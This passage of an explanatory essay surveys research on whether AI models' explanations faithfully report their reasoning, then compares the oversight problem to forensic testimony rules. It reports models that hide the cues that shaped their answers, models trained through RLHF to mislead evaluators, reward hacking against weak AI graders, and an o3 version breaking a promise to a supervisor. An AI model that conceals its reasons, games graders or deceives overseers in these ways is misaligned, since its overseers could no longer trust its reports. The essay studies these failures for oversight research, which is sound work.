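Randomness makes the test harder to interpret. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, and that removing a comma can change its answer. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 100 questions, but would have switched on 20 of them if the researchers had asked again without a hint. The hint didn't influence those 20 answers, so a model that disclosed every hint that affected it would score 80%, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that it hid the hint's influence on the other 20. They can correct for this by repeating the question without the hint and counting how often the answer changes anyway.

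Researchers can also insert the cue into the reasoning itself. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) added fragments to models' traces that told them to leave an expected item out of the answer. One extreme fragment gave hatred of humans as the reason to leave out Einstein, while a milder one gave the reason that pseudo-scientific groups had adopted his name. As the title indicates, such fragments shaped the answers, but the models didn't admit it. A model might deny the influence of a planted thought because it is so unlike what the model normally writes, so the result may exaggerate how often models conceal their own reasons. Still, an overseer who sees only the final answer and a later explanation could miss a reason that is written plainly in the trace.

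### Predicting the model's next answer

Hint tests work only when the hint changes the model's answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that this happens less and less with newer models, which leaves too few cases to score. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company acknowledges that it had no workable test dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning. The problem doesn't yet affect every model, since *Lie to Me* scored more than 10,000 cases.

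Mayne and colleagues propose testing whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case, as it should if it correctly describes how the model decides. This test doesn't depend on tricking the model. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease in one patient but not in another whose description differs only in age. Age must have affected the answer, so an explanation of the first answer should give the observer some reason to expect the second.

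In the test, a model answers a question and explains its answer. Another model, the *predictor*, sees the question and answer and predicts how the first model will answer a similar question. It makes one prediction without the explanation and another with it. If A is the share of correct predictions, the *Normalized Simulatability Gain* (NSG) is

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

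The top is the improvement that the explanation brings, and the bottom is the largest improvement possible. For GPT-5.2, predictors were right 72.5% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them:

$$\frac{0.8205-0.7250}{1-0.7250}=\frac{0.0955}{0.2750}\approx0.347$$

Explanations reduced the number of wrong predictions from about 275 to about 180 in every 1,000, or by roughly a third. A score of 1 would mean that explanations made prediction perfect, and a negative score would mean that they made it worse.

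Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about topics such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. For most topics, they took both questions from real records that differed in one or two features, because artificial changes can produce patients who make no medical sense. Every model's explanations helped on average, providing 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. The smallest model did worst, but size made no clear difference among the larger commercial models.

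An explanation could help the predictor without revealing anything about the model that wrote it. Predictors tended to expect the answer to change when it didn't, and any text defending the original answer might correct this. When the answer stayed the same, one predictor expected a change 39% of the time without an explanation and 20% of the time with one.

To check for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. For GPT-5 models, the replacements scored 31.7%, while the models' own explanations scored 35.9%. In the other families, the models' own explanations had an advantage of between 1.7 and 3.0 percentage points. These differences are too consistent to be chance, so a model's own explanations do seem to contain some information about it that another model's don't. But most of the gain doesn't depend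 on this information, since another model's explanation is almost as useful.

The two most accurate predictors also improved less, by about 5 percentage points compared with 11 or 12 for the others. This is roughly a quarter of the possible improvement by the formula above, rather than a third. An overseer who already knows a model well may learn little from its explanations.

### Explanations that pointed the wrong way

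Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. Between about 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, depending on the model, with a rate of about 7% for the leading models. Some of these predictions would probably have been wrong without the explanation too, so the figures don't measure how often explanations cause errors.

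In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight and explained that the numbers were equal, so it followed the principle of not taking active measures. Mayne and colleagues then swapped the sexes, so that going straight would kill the women. Under the stated principle, GPT-5.2 would have continued straight again, but it chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

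Sparing the women accounts for both choices, while the stated principle accounts for only the first. Someone who read only the first explanation would have found it sensible. Two answers can't prove that sex was the reason, because the model might choose differently if asked again, but repeating both versions many times could show whether it was.

Explanations were least useful for moral dilemmas, with an average gain of 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes. One Gemma 3 model scored −30% on dilemmas, so observers would have predicted its choices better without its explanations. The results for other topics mostly don't support the idea that models are hiding prejudices. When models judged people's incomes, for example, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. The models may have been bad at describing how they weighed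 the most relevant facts.

Variation in the model's answers doesn't explain most of the failures either. Qwen3-32B sometimes varies its answer, so even an observer who knew its most likely answer to every question would score only 78%, but its explanations scored 36%.

### Checks against the model's internal workings

An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 was false, but it would do very well on a prediction test, because anyone who believed it would correctly predict Claude's answers to other simple sums. Similarly, if a model follows a hint without mentioning it, its explanation may still correctly predict its answers when there is no hint. Omitting a cue, failing to predict behaviour and misreporting the computation are different failures, so a good score on a test for one is little evidence that an explanation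 avoids the others.

Only tests that examine the model's internals can detect the last kind directly. The Anthropic researchers who studied Claude's addition also asked it for the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily calculate. Claude claimed to have calculated it, but the researchers found no sign of the calculation inside the network. When they suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from it to find intermediate steps that would lead there, so the written steps only looked like a derivation.

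*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) used a method that is easier to apply to many examples. The researchers collected three kinds of reasoning. For the genuine kind, a model solved a problem step by step and got it right. For the post-hoc kind, they gave the model the correct answer and asked for convincing reasoning that led to it. For the hint-induced kind, they took questions the model had got wrong, added a user's tentative suggestion of the right answer, and kept the responses in which the model switched to this answer without mentioning the suggestion.

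The researchers then removed the instructions and suggestions, and recorded the network's internal activity at the end of each question and its reasoning. They used a simple statistical classifier, called a *probe*, to try to distinguish the different kinds of reasoning based on this activity. According to the study's title, detection based on metrics fails where models are wrong, which is where an overseer needs it most. Probes might therefore catch things that other methods miss.

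However, once the researchers had removed the hint, the network's activity depended only on the question and the written reasoning, so this kind of probe doesn't record how the model reached its answer. Anything it detects must have left some mark on the text, even if no human reader would notice it. The genuine and hint-induced reasoning also came from different questions. The model had solved all the problems in the genuine set and initially failed all those in the hint-induced set, so a probe could do well partly by recognising difficult questions. Testing it on questions of equal difficulty would rule this out.

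### Reasoning text as working memory

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, argue that a reasoning trace is better understood as working memory and that it's a mistake to read it as a report. Imagine solving a problem in a room with a whiteboard, where you lose your memory every ten seconds. Each time, you can read the board and add one word. You would write down whatever you needed to continue, perhaps in abbreviations, and leave out most of the thinking in between. Someone who read the board afterwards could easily misunderstand it.

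A language model works under a similar restriction. It produces text in small pieces called *tokens*, and each new token depends on the text so far:

$$S_{k+1}=S_k\oplus M(S_k)$$

Here $S_k$ is the text after k steps, $M(S_k)$ is the token the model computes from it, and ⊕ means adding that token to the end. Only the text carries over to the next step, apart from stored results that the model could recompute from it.

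Levy and colleagues illustrate the difference between memory and explanation with the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14. A program can calculate the next one from these:

$$1\times14+1\times5+2\times2+5\times1+14\times1=42$$

The program can't calculate 42 without the earlier numbers, but someone who saw only "1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42" wouldn't learn about the multiplication. The numbers could even be in code. A program that adds 10 to each number before writing it down, and subtracts 10 before calculating, would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and still reach 42. Similarly, "I need to reconsider this approach" might have a function in a model's computation that has nothing to do with reconsidering.

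The example proves that useful working memory can be unreadable, but it doesn't prove that models' traces are. Levy and colleagues cite experiments in which models ignored details of their own reasoning, or learned to give correct answers after irrelevant text. But Mayne and colleagues found that other models were better at predicting Qwen 3 models' behaviour after reading their traces, so the ordinary meaning of the words must carry some information about how these models decide.

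The same models' explanations to users helped even more, although they averaged 135 words to the traces' 722. This may be because traces serve as working memory, and notes that help someone finish a calculation needn't describe it well. The important points may also have been harder to find in the longer traces. An overseer shouldn't assume that the longest and rawest text gives the best account of a decision.

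### What a faithful explanation gives an overseer

Suppose a model clears a patient of heart disease and faithfully explains that it relied on normal cholesterol and blood pressure and gave no weight to the chest pain. A doctor who thinks the chest pain matters can reject the diagnosis. The doctor can also predict that the model will clear other patients with similar results, and warn colleagues. An unfaithful explanation that the model had weighed the chest pain carefully would have hidden the problem for both this patient and later ones.

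But a faithful explanation can accompany a wrong diagnosis, just as the adding program that never carries shows its working accurately and gets the sum wrong. A high NSG doesn't rule this out, because NSG compares predictions with the model's own answers, not the correct ones, so the doctor still has to judge the reasons.

Searston and Chin want courts to hear accuracy figures, which help a court assess how likely a fingerprint match is to be right. The figures don't show whether a particular examiner declared the match because of the ridges or because the police had mentioned a confession. A faithful account would reveal the reason, if the examiner could give one.

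Averages also give little assurance about a single important case. Mayne and colleagues warn that their results may not be enough where safety requires a guarantee against the worst case. They tested models that had no clear reason to misreport their reasoning, and consider it an open question whether the results would hold for models that did.

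## Training experiments in which explanations are rewarded for convincing the grader

Training can reward a model for misreporting its reasoning. Developers often reward a model when a grader approves of its answer, and the grader may judge the answer partly by the explanation.

### How rewarding approval can reward wrong answers

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a model answers many questions, a grader scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model to give high-scoring kinds of answers more often. Paying people to score every answer would cost too much, so developers usually train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict people's scores. Sometimes an existing language model grades the answers instead.

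The training algorithm adjusts the model using only the grader's scores. A wrong answer with an explanation that convinces the grader gets the same score as a right answer, so the model becomes more likely to write explanations of that kind, even if nobody intends this.

Let p be the share of answers that are right, h the share of right answers the grader approves, and f the share of wrong answers the grader approves. Then

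$$\text{approval}=p\,h+(1-p)\,f$$

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and the grader approves 54 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones. The model's explanations are three times as likely to convince the grader when the answer is right as when it is wrong (a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.30), and 82% of the approved answers are right. Training then makes the explanations more convincing without correcting any answers, and the grader now approves 57 of the right answers and 34 of the wrong ones. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.95/0.85, or about 1.1, and only 63% of the approved answers are right. A developer who watched only the approval rate would see it rise from 66% to 91% and think the model had improved a lot.

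The incentive to be right also shrinks. Replacing a wrong answer with a right one raises the chance of approval by h − f, which is 0.6 before training and 0.1 afterwards. Whether training goes this way depends on what the model can learn more easily. If it can easily learn to get more answers right, p may rise first.

### The human-feedback experiment and its critics

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with human evaluators. One model read a question about a story of roughly 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the story. Another model wrote short programs. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it.

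Wen and colleagues trained the story model with two different reward models. One imitated people's judgments of arguments about such stories, and the other imitated the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests of each program, because evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

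| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the answers after training, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. They were still making an effort, as they used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on the programs than before.

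Before training, the story model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws, such as defending A at the start and B at the end. Training made the arguments more consistent. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for correct answers, it answered more questions correctly and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute what the experiment shows. Their full critique on ICLR Blogposts reports that the training software cut the stories so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer to about 87% of the questions. The reward model was never given the stories. When they supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer model and the original cuts, accuracy stayed close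 to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose.

In a section of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues replied that hiding the story from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long text, and that popular training software often cuts inputs short. The first point is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why a developer would hide most of the story from the model that has to answer. With most of the story missing, p could hardly rise, so making its arguments more convincing was almost the only way for the model to earn more reward.

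The experiment is therefore decent evidence about tasks where the model can't learn to be right and the grader can't check, but weak evidence about ordinary training. The critics accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead. They also retrained only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human evaluations, so nobody knows how often the corrected model's remaining mistakes would fool people. The programming result may be more reliable, since the software cut only about a third of the problems, but it also needs to be repeated.

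### AI models as graders

AI graders are also easy to sway. In the picture experiment by Cai and colleagues, explanations made AI judges accept more answers, both right and wrong. Of the wrong answers that a judge called "definitely incorrect" when it saw no explanation, it accepted between 36% and 39% when they came with a plausible explanation, but only 10% when they came with vague filler instead.

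Persuasion techniques made wrong answers no more convincing than plain justifications did. Cai and colleagues had a model write arguments using 41 such techniques, including threats, and these reduced judges' rejection of wrong answers by 12.5 percentage points on average, compared with 12.7 for plain justifications. An explanation borrowed from a different question increased their rejection of right answers by 31 points. The judges seem to have checked whether the text supported the answer more carefully than whether the picture supported the text.

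When wrong answers came with explanations, the eight open models rejected about 20 points fewer of them, and four of the six commercial models rejected 4 to 13 points fewer. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more, although explanations swayed Luna on a separate set of questions. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) also found that the mere presence of fluent reasoning easily swayed weak judges. Strong judges were more selective, but high-quality wrong reasoning still misled them.

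In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics and rewarded it when a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, accepted its solutions. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while the reward kept rising and the grader's verdicts became less closely related to the truth. This happened sooner with an even weaker grader.

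This is better evidence for the mechanism than the story experiment, because the model and the grader both saw the whole problem and the model had room to improve. It improved at first, and the damage came from further training. On a task without known answers, a developer would have no obvious way to tell when to stop training.

### Following the grader more as training goes on

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues studied four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one training run, without safety training. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents said that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and that users preferred double ones. For another, they said the reverse. Neither style is better, so if the first copy used single quotation marks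 more than the second, the model was favoring the grader's preference over the users'.

Across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided with the grader more than the earlier ones did. When the conflict in the documents was between users and OpenAI's leadership instead, the balance between the two sides changed comparatively little, so the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to everything in the documents.

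Another test required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time after training on documents describing the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% of the time after training on documents describing it as rewarding honesty. An early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

If graders reward convincing explanations, a model like the late version will presumably write them whether or not its answers are right. But Højmark and colleagues measured coding style and dishonest actions, not whether later versions wrote more persuasive explanations or whether graders accepted more of their wrong answers. The evidence also comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks. And siding with the grader would do little harm to explanations if the grader approved only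 accurate ones.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can also make its solutions harder for overseers to judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model this way on grade-school mathematics. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people given 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors in judging these solutions as in judging those from less heavily trained models.

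Kirchner and colleagues' remedy trains two models in turn. A small *verifier* learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers. A *prover*, which took about 1,000 times as much computing power to train, then learns two roles. In the "helpful" role it is rewarded for right solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convince it. The wrong solutions become training material for the next verifier, so a mistake that convinced one verifier is less likely to convince the next. Retraining the verifier lowers f after the sneaky role has raised it.

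In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. An early sneaky solution contained the error 5 × 9 = 36. A later one gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications in the later solution are correct, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake.

This training raised the accuracy of the helpful solutions about half as much as training for correctness alone did, and people could judge them as well as solutions from before the training. When Kirchner and colleagues instead rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, although some verifiers learned to resist after several rounds of retraining. In a pilot study with design flaws, people became no better at judging the resulting solutions.

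The method needs problems with known answers, but overseers most need help with problems whose answers they don't know. Training on the first kind may transfer to the second, but Kirchner and colleagues used only one fairly easy set of problems and didn't test this. The size of the verifier also mattered. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, and one 10,000 times smaller made training unstable.

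*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes avoiding the loss of accuracy by training one model to solve problems and another to translate its solutions into a checkable form. The translation may not be faithful, but it only has to be checkable, like the route drawn through Fok and Weld's maze.

### Debate between models

A two-sided explanation puts both cases in one text, whereas in a *debate* two models defend different answers and attack each other's arguments. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. A tool marked which of the debaters' quotations appeared in the story. For comparison, some judges heard a single *consultant*, who defended the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

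| What the judge had | Human judges' accuracy | AI judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | 60% | 48% |
| One consultant | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

Each answer was equally likely to be right beforehand, so the likelihood ratio of a judge's choice equals the odds that the choice was right. For AI judges, the ratio was 54/46, or about 1.2, with a consultant and 76/24, or about 3.2, with debaters. For human judges, it was about 3.5 with a consultant and about 7.3 with debaters.

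Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model expected a judge to favour. They made this choice without using the right answers. As the models grew more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate with consultants. Selection helped debaters with the right answer more than their opponents, but it helped consultants defending the wrong answer more than those defending the right one. Khan and colleagues measured these trends only with AI judges, so the trends may not hold for people.

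Greater persuasiveness led to more right answers under fairly specific conditions. One debater always defended the right answer, so the judge never had to choose between two wrong ones. The right answer was also easier to defend, and the judge could trust the marked quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was true.

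Later results are mixed. Kenton and colleagues cite Elasky and colleagues (2026), who found that debate without training helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four kinds of oversight game. Debate did best for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, but every method did worse as the system grew stronger. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) states its main finding in its title. That finding is a problem for developers, who would mostly use AI judges during training because people are slow and expensive.

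Still, Kenton and colleagues got useful results from a weak AI judge. In their version of debate, one copy of the model solved a problem and another criticised the solution. The judge voted eight times. If six votes accepted the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model rewarded for answers that were actually correct. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, and the judge's verdicts stayed about as closely related to the truth.

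Adding a critic worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the criticism. Without a limit, critics wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time because the judge favoured long texts. In a similar experiment they cite, by Wells and colleagues (2026), the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. A critic can therefore make a judge reject right answers as well as wrong ones. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but a critic may need more to explain a subtle mistake in a long proof.

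## Rules and procedures that judge validity apart from persuasiveness

Once Kenton and colleagues limited the length of a critic's objections, the critic could no longer win just by writing more. Courts and forensic laboratories have tried similar limits on human experts. Some control the words an expert uses in front of a jury, others control what the expert knows while examining the evidence, and a few require proof that a method works before a jury hears its results.

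### Limits on claims of certainty

Forensic examiners used to tell American juries that they held an opinion "to a reasonable degree of scientific certainty". The phrase has no agreed scientific meaning, though it sounds like a measurement. According to the Office of Justice Programs, the Attorney General's office directed federal laboratories in September 2016 to stop using it and asked prosecutors to avoid it unless a judge required it.

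The Justice Department has approved wording for testimony and reports on more than a dozen kinds of evidence. Its *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports for the Forensic Latent Print Discipline* (2020) allows a fingerprint examiner to report an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result. The examiner may not claim to be infallible or 100% certain, or say that a print came from one person "to the exclusion of all other sources". Examiners may mention how many comparisons they have done as part of their qualifications, but not as a measure of accuracy. The department's 2023 wording for firearms examiners sets almost the same rules for bullets and cartridge cases.

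These rules would bar a federal examiner from calling a match a "100% identification", as the FBI did with Brandon Mayfield's print. But they don't bind state or local laboratories, and *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reporting for Fingerprints*, on the website Forensic Resources, argues that the approved wording still goes beyond what the data support.

By definition, an examiner who declares an identification believes the probability that the two prints came from different sources is "so small that it is negligible". The rules forbid examiners to put a number on this probability without suitable data, but calling it negligible is also a claim about its size. The probability depends on more than the prints, because when fewer of the compared pairs come from the same finger, a larger share of declared matches is wrong. So an examiner can't call the probability negligible without assuming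 something about the rest of the case, which is the jury's job to judge.

In a law review article, Cole and a colleague criticise the Department for describing an examiner's conclusion as a "decision". They find this an odd word for the result of a scientific analysis, because it suggests choice and preference. The objection matters in practice because an examiner who decides that two prints match has already chosen how likely a match must be before it is worth acting on. That threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and the jury doesn't know what threshold the examiner chose.

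There is little evidence that the new wording changes how jurors judge a case. Garrett, Scurich and Crozier (2020), in *Mock Jurors’ Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony*, tested seven versions of a firearms examiner's conclusion. The forensic statistics centre CSAFE reports that 1,420 people took part and that the versions ranged from a simple identification to a statement that the defendant's gun "cannot be excluded". Only that last, most limited version seemed likely to have the effect judges intend when they restrict an examiner's language. Cross-examination made no difference. The fingerprint experiments by Garrett and Mitchell had similar results.

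Stetson University (2025) quotes a 2011 Massachusetts ruling against phrases such as "absolute certainty" and a 2019 federal opinion that allowed an expert to testify only "to a reasonable degree of ballistic certainty". The Justice Department had already told its own laboratories to stop using phrases like the second one.

"Cannot exclude" works because it states a different conclusion, but that conclusion may be too weak. If examiners declare a match 60 times as often when the bullet came from the gun as when it didn't, a jury that hears only that they couldn't exclude the gun will undervalue the evidence. Examiners should base their wording on test results, but the Department's rules don't require them to report any.

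Jurors can't be expected to enforce the rules either. LaBat, Goldfarb and colleagues note in *A Forensic Science Informational Video Can Help Mock Jurors* that jurors are not sensitive to breaches of testimony guidelines, and they made a video to help. A lawyer who knows the rules can object, but the rules can also help the side that wants the evidence admitted, even though keeping to approved wording doesn't make a forensic comparison more accurate. In *U.S. v. Green* (2024), the defence wanted to restrict a firearms expert's testimony, and the prosecution replied that the expert should be free to testify within the Department's approved wording.

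### Numbers in place of assurances

Some laboratories report a likelihood ratio instead of a match. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes recommended this in 2015, and the US Army's crime laboratory began using software in 2017 to quantify the similarity between fingerprints. The European guideline also suggests wording for the ratios, describing support as "moderately strong" for a ratio between 100 and 1,000 and as "extremely strong" only for a ratio above a million.

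The Justice Department describes the support for a fingerprint identification as "extremely strong" without giving a ratio. In the 2022 study, the ratio for a declared match averaged about 300, though it was higher for most examiners. Even a ratio ten times as high would rate only as "strong" on the European scale.

The main advantage of expressing the strength of evidence as a number is that researchers can check it. If a laboratory reports likelihood ratios of about 1,000 too often for prints from different fingers, it has to recalibrate. Researchers can't test a phrase like "extremely strong" this way until someone defines how strong that is. Numbers can still mislead, for example when a ratio leaves out the examiner's own mistakes.

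### Recording a judgment before seeing the comparison

Fingerprint examiners often revise their reading of a blurred print from a crime scene after they see the suspect's clear one. *Linear sequential unmasking*, which Itiel Dror and colleagues proposed in 2015, controls the order in which examiners see the evidence. They first study the crime scene print, mark its features and record how confident they are in each one. Only then do they see the suspect's print. They can still make changes, but they must record them separately, and the procedure restricts how much they can revise the features they were confident about. It also withholds information such as a confession or a previous conviction, because this has no bearing on whether the ridges agree.

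PCAST recommended the core of this procedure for fingerprints in 2016, and the FBI changed its rules in this direction after the Mayfield case. Under such rules, anyone who reviewed Terry Green's file could have seen how many changes he had made after looking at Mayfield's print. That might have prompted a closer look, but it wouldn't necessarily have prevented the mistake, because many of the similarities were real.

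The procedure addresses a problem that experiments have clearly demonstrated. Whether it reduces false matches is much harder to establish, because they are so rare. Suppose the false positive rate is 0.2% and sequential unmasking halves it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual level of significance, researchers would need roughly

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.002\times0.998+0.001\times0.999)}{(0.002-0.001)^2}\approx23{,}500$$

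comparisons of prints from different fingers under each procedure. The whole 2022 study collected 14,224 responses. So the case for unmasking rests mainly on its low cost and on the evidence of bias, and it would be unreasonable to wait for a trial of that size.

This trial is feasible with AI. An overseer could record a verdict on an AI's answer before reading the explanation, then read it and record any change. If 60 of 100 changed verdicts went from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong, the explanations would have helped a little. An even split would mean that they had changed people's minds without improving overall accuracy. Spillner and colleagues found that asking people to commit themselves first had mixed effects on over-reliance, but the record would be useful even if the procedure didn't improve accuracy.

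### Verification without the first result

In *blind verification*, the second examiner doesn't know what the first one concluded. The FBI introduced it for some fingerprint cases after the Mayfield mistake.

Hiding a first examiner's conclusion from a second may not always make the second more accurate. In 2009, Glenn Langenburg, Christophe Champod and Pat Wertheim tested 43 fingerprint experts, some of whom were told what an earlier examiner had supposedly concluded. Those experts were more cautious than the ones who were told nothing, giving fewer definite answers and fewer wrong ones. Novices, by contrast, tended to follow a wrong suggestion. The experts were volunteers who may have suspected a trick, and a colleague's verdict in real casework carries social pressure that is hard to reproduce in an experiment.

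Its more certain benefit is that agreement between two examiners counts for more when the first verdict can't have caused it.

Developers can withhold the first model's explanation from AI judges. In the picture experiment by Cai and colleagues, judges without explanations were mostly just stricter. Withholding the explanation therefore helps if the judges were too lenient, but not if they can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

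### Validation duties in England and Wales and ISO 21043

England and Wales regulate forensic laboratories as well as expert testimony. The Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 gave an existing regulator legal powers, and the regulator's Code of Practice took effect in October 2023. The code requires laboratories to validate a method for its intended use before using it in casework, and experts have to declare whether they complied. If they didn't, the court may take this into account, but the evidence isn't automatically inadmissible. In 2011 the Law Commission recommended a stricter statutory reliability test, but the government declined to introduce it.

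*ISO 21043*, an international standard for forensic science, covers the process from the crime scene to the report. Its parts on analysis, interpretation and reporting came out in 2025. The part on interpretation concerns how probable the findings would be under each side's account of events, which are the probabilities a likelihood ratio compares. The standard is voluntary unless a regulator, a customer or a court requires it.

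Both come closer than the American wording rules to requiring tested accuracy. But a laboratory can validate a method badly, for instance by testing it only on clear prints, and an auditor who checks that a validation report exists may not notice. It would be hard to find a before-and-after comparison of error rates that shows the Code's effect.

England has no such duty for computer evidence. Its courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Over about 15 years, hundreds of people who ran local post offices were convicted after the Post Office's Horizon accounting software showed money missing. The software had faults, but the defendants could not easily prove it because they had no access to its records.

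### The 2023 change to Rule 702

American judges have had the power to exclude untested expert evidence since *Daubert*, but many left doubts about the reliability of an expert's method to the jury, as a matter of *weight*, instead of deciding them first as a matter of *admissibility*. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives this as one reason for the December 2023 amendment to the rule on expert evidence. The rule now states that the side calling the expert must show the judge that each requirement is more likely than not met. The committee, which drafts the federal rules of evidence, now wants to write the same standard into Rule 104, the general rule on admissibility.

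If a judge leaves it to the jury to decide whether expert testimony is reliable, jurors hear the fluent expert first and have to discount the testimony afterwards if it is unreliable. Mock-trial research suggests that cross-examination does not consistently get them to discount it.

Some appeal courts have taken the amendment seriously. In *Engilis v. Monsanto* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld the exclusion of an expert who blamed a weedkiller for a man's cancer without reliably ruling out obesity as the cause, and it rejected the idea that the rule favours admission. That was a civil case, and civil defendants can usually afford their own experts. Change in forensic evidence has been slower. The Department of Justice's *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports* records that the Department reviewed the amendment and concluded that its own approved wording needed no changes.

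The committee's note to the amendment gives judges good reason to reconsider forensic testimony. It advises forensic experts to avoid claiming absolute certainty when their method is subjective, and judges to obtain an estimate of the error rate where possible. Maryland's highest court went further under state law, holding four to three in *Abruquah v. State* (2023) that a firearms examiner should not have testified that bullets came from the defendant's gun, because the studies didn't support such a definite conclusion.

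Other courts rely on precedent. In *United States v. Crisp* (2003), a federal appeals court upheld fingerprint evidence largely because courts and experts had accepted it for so long, while a dissenting judge objected that the prosecution hadn't shown it was reliable. Large black-box studies have since provided much of the missing evidence, so the majority's conclusion has held up fairly well. But the same reasoning would have justified admitting bite-mark evidence, which courts also accepted for decades.

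Later favourable rulings add little evidence if the first judge examined no tests and the rest cited the first. Similarly, in Goldman's example, a guru's disciples add little evidence by agreeing with him, because they believe whatever he says. Precedent is an even worse guide to software, because the version in today's case may differ from the one the earlier court considered.

### Proposed Rule 707 on AI evidence

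Rule 702 applies to experts, including those who use AI, but it doesn't clearly apply when a non-expert reports an AI's output. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) quotes law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. No rule squarely prevents this testimony. The jury would hear a conclusion from a source nobody can cross-examine, through a witness who can't say how often that source is wrong.

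The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (May 2025) recommended publishing a new Rule 707, and the proposal went out for comment that August. Under the proposed rule, "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the requirements of Rule 702 if the same evidence would count as expert testimony coming from a person.

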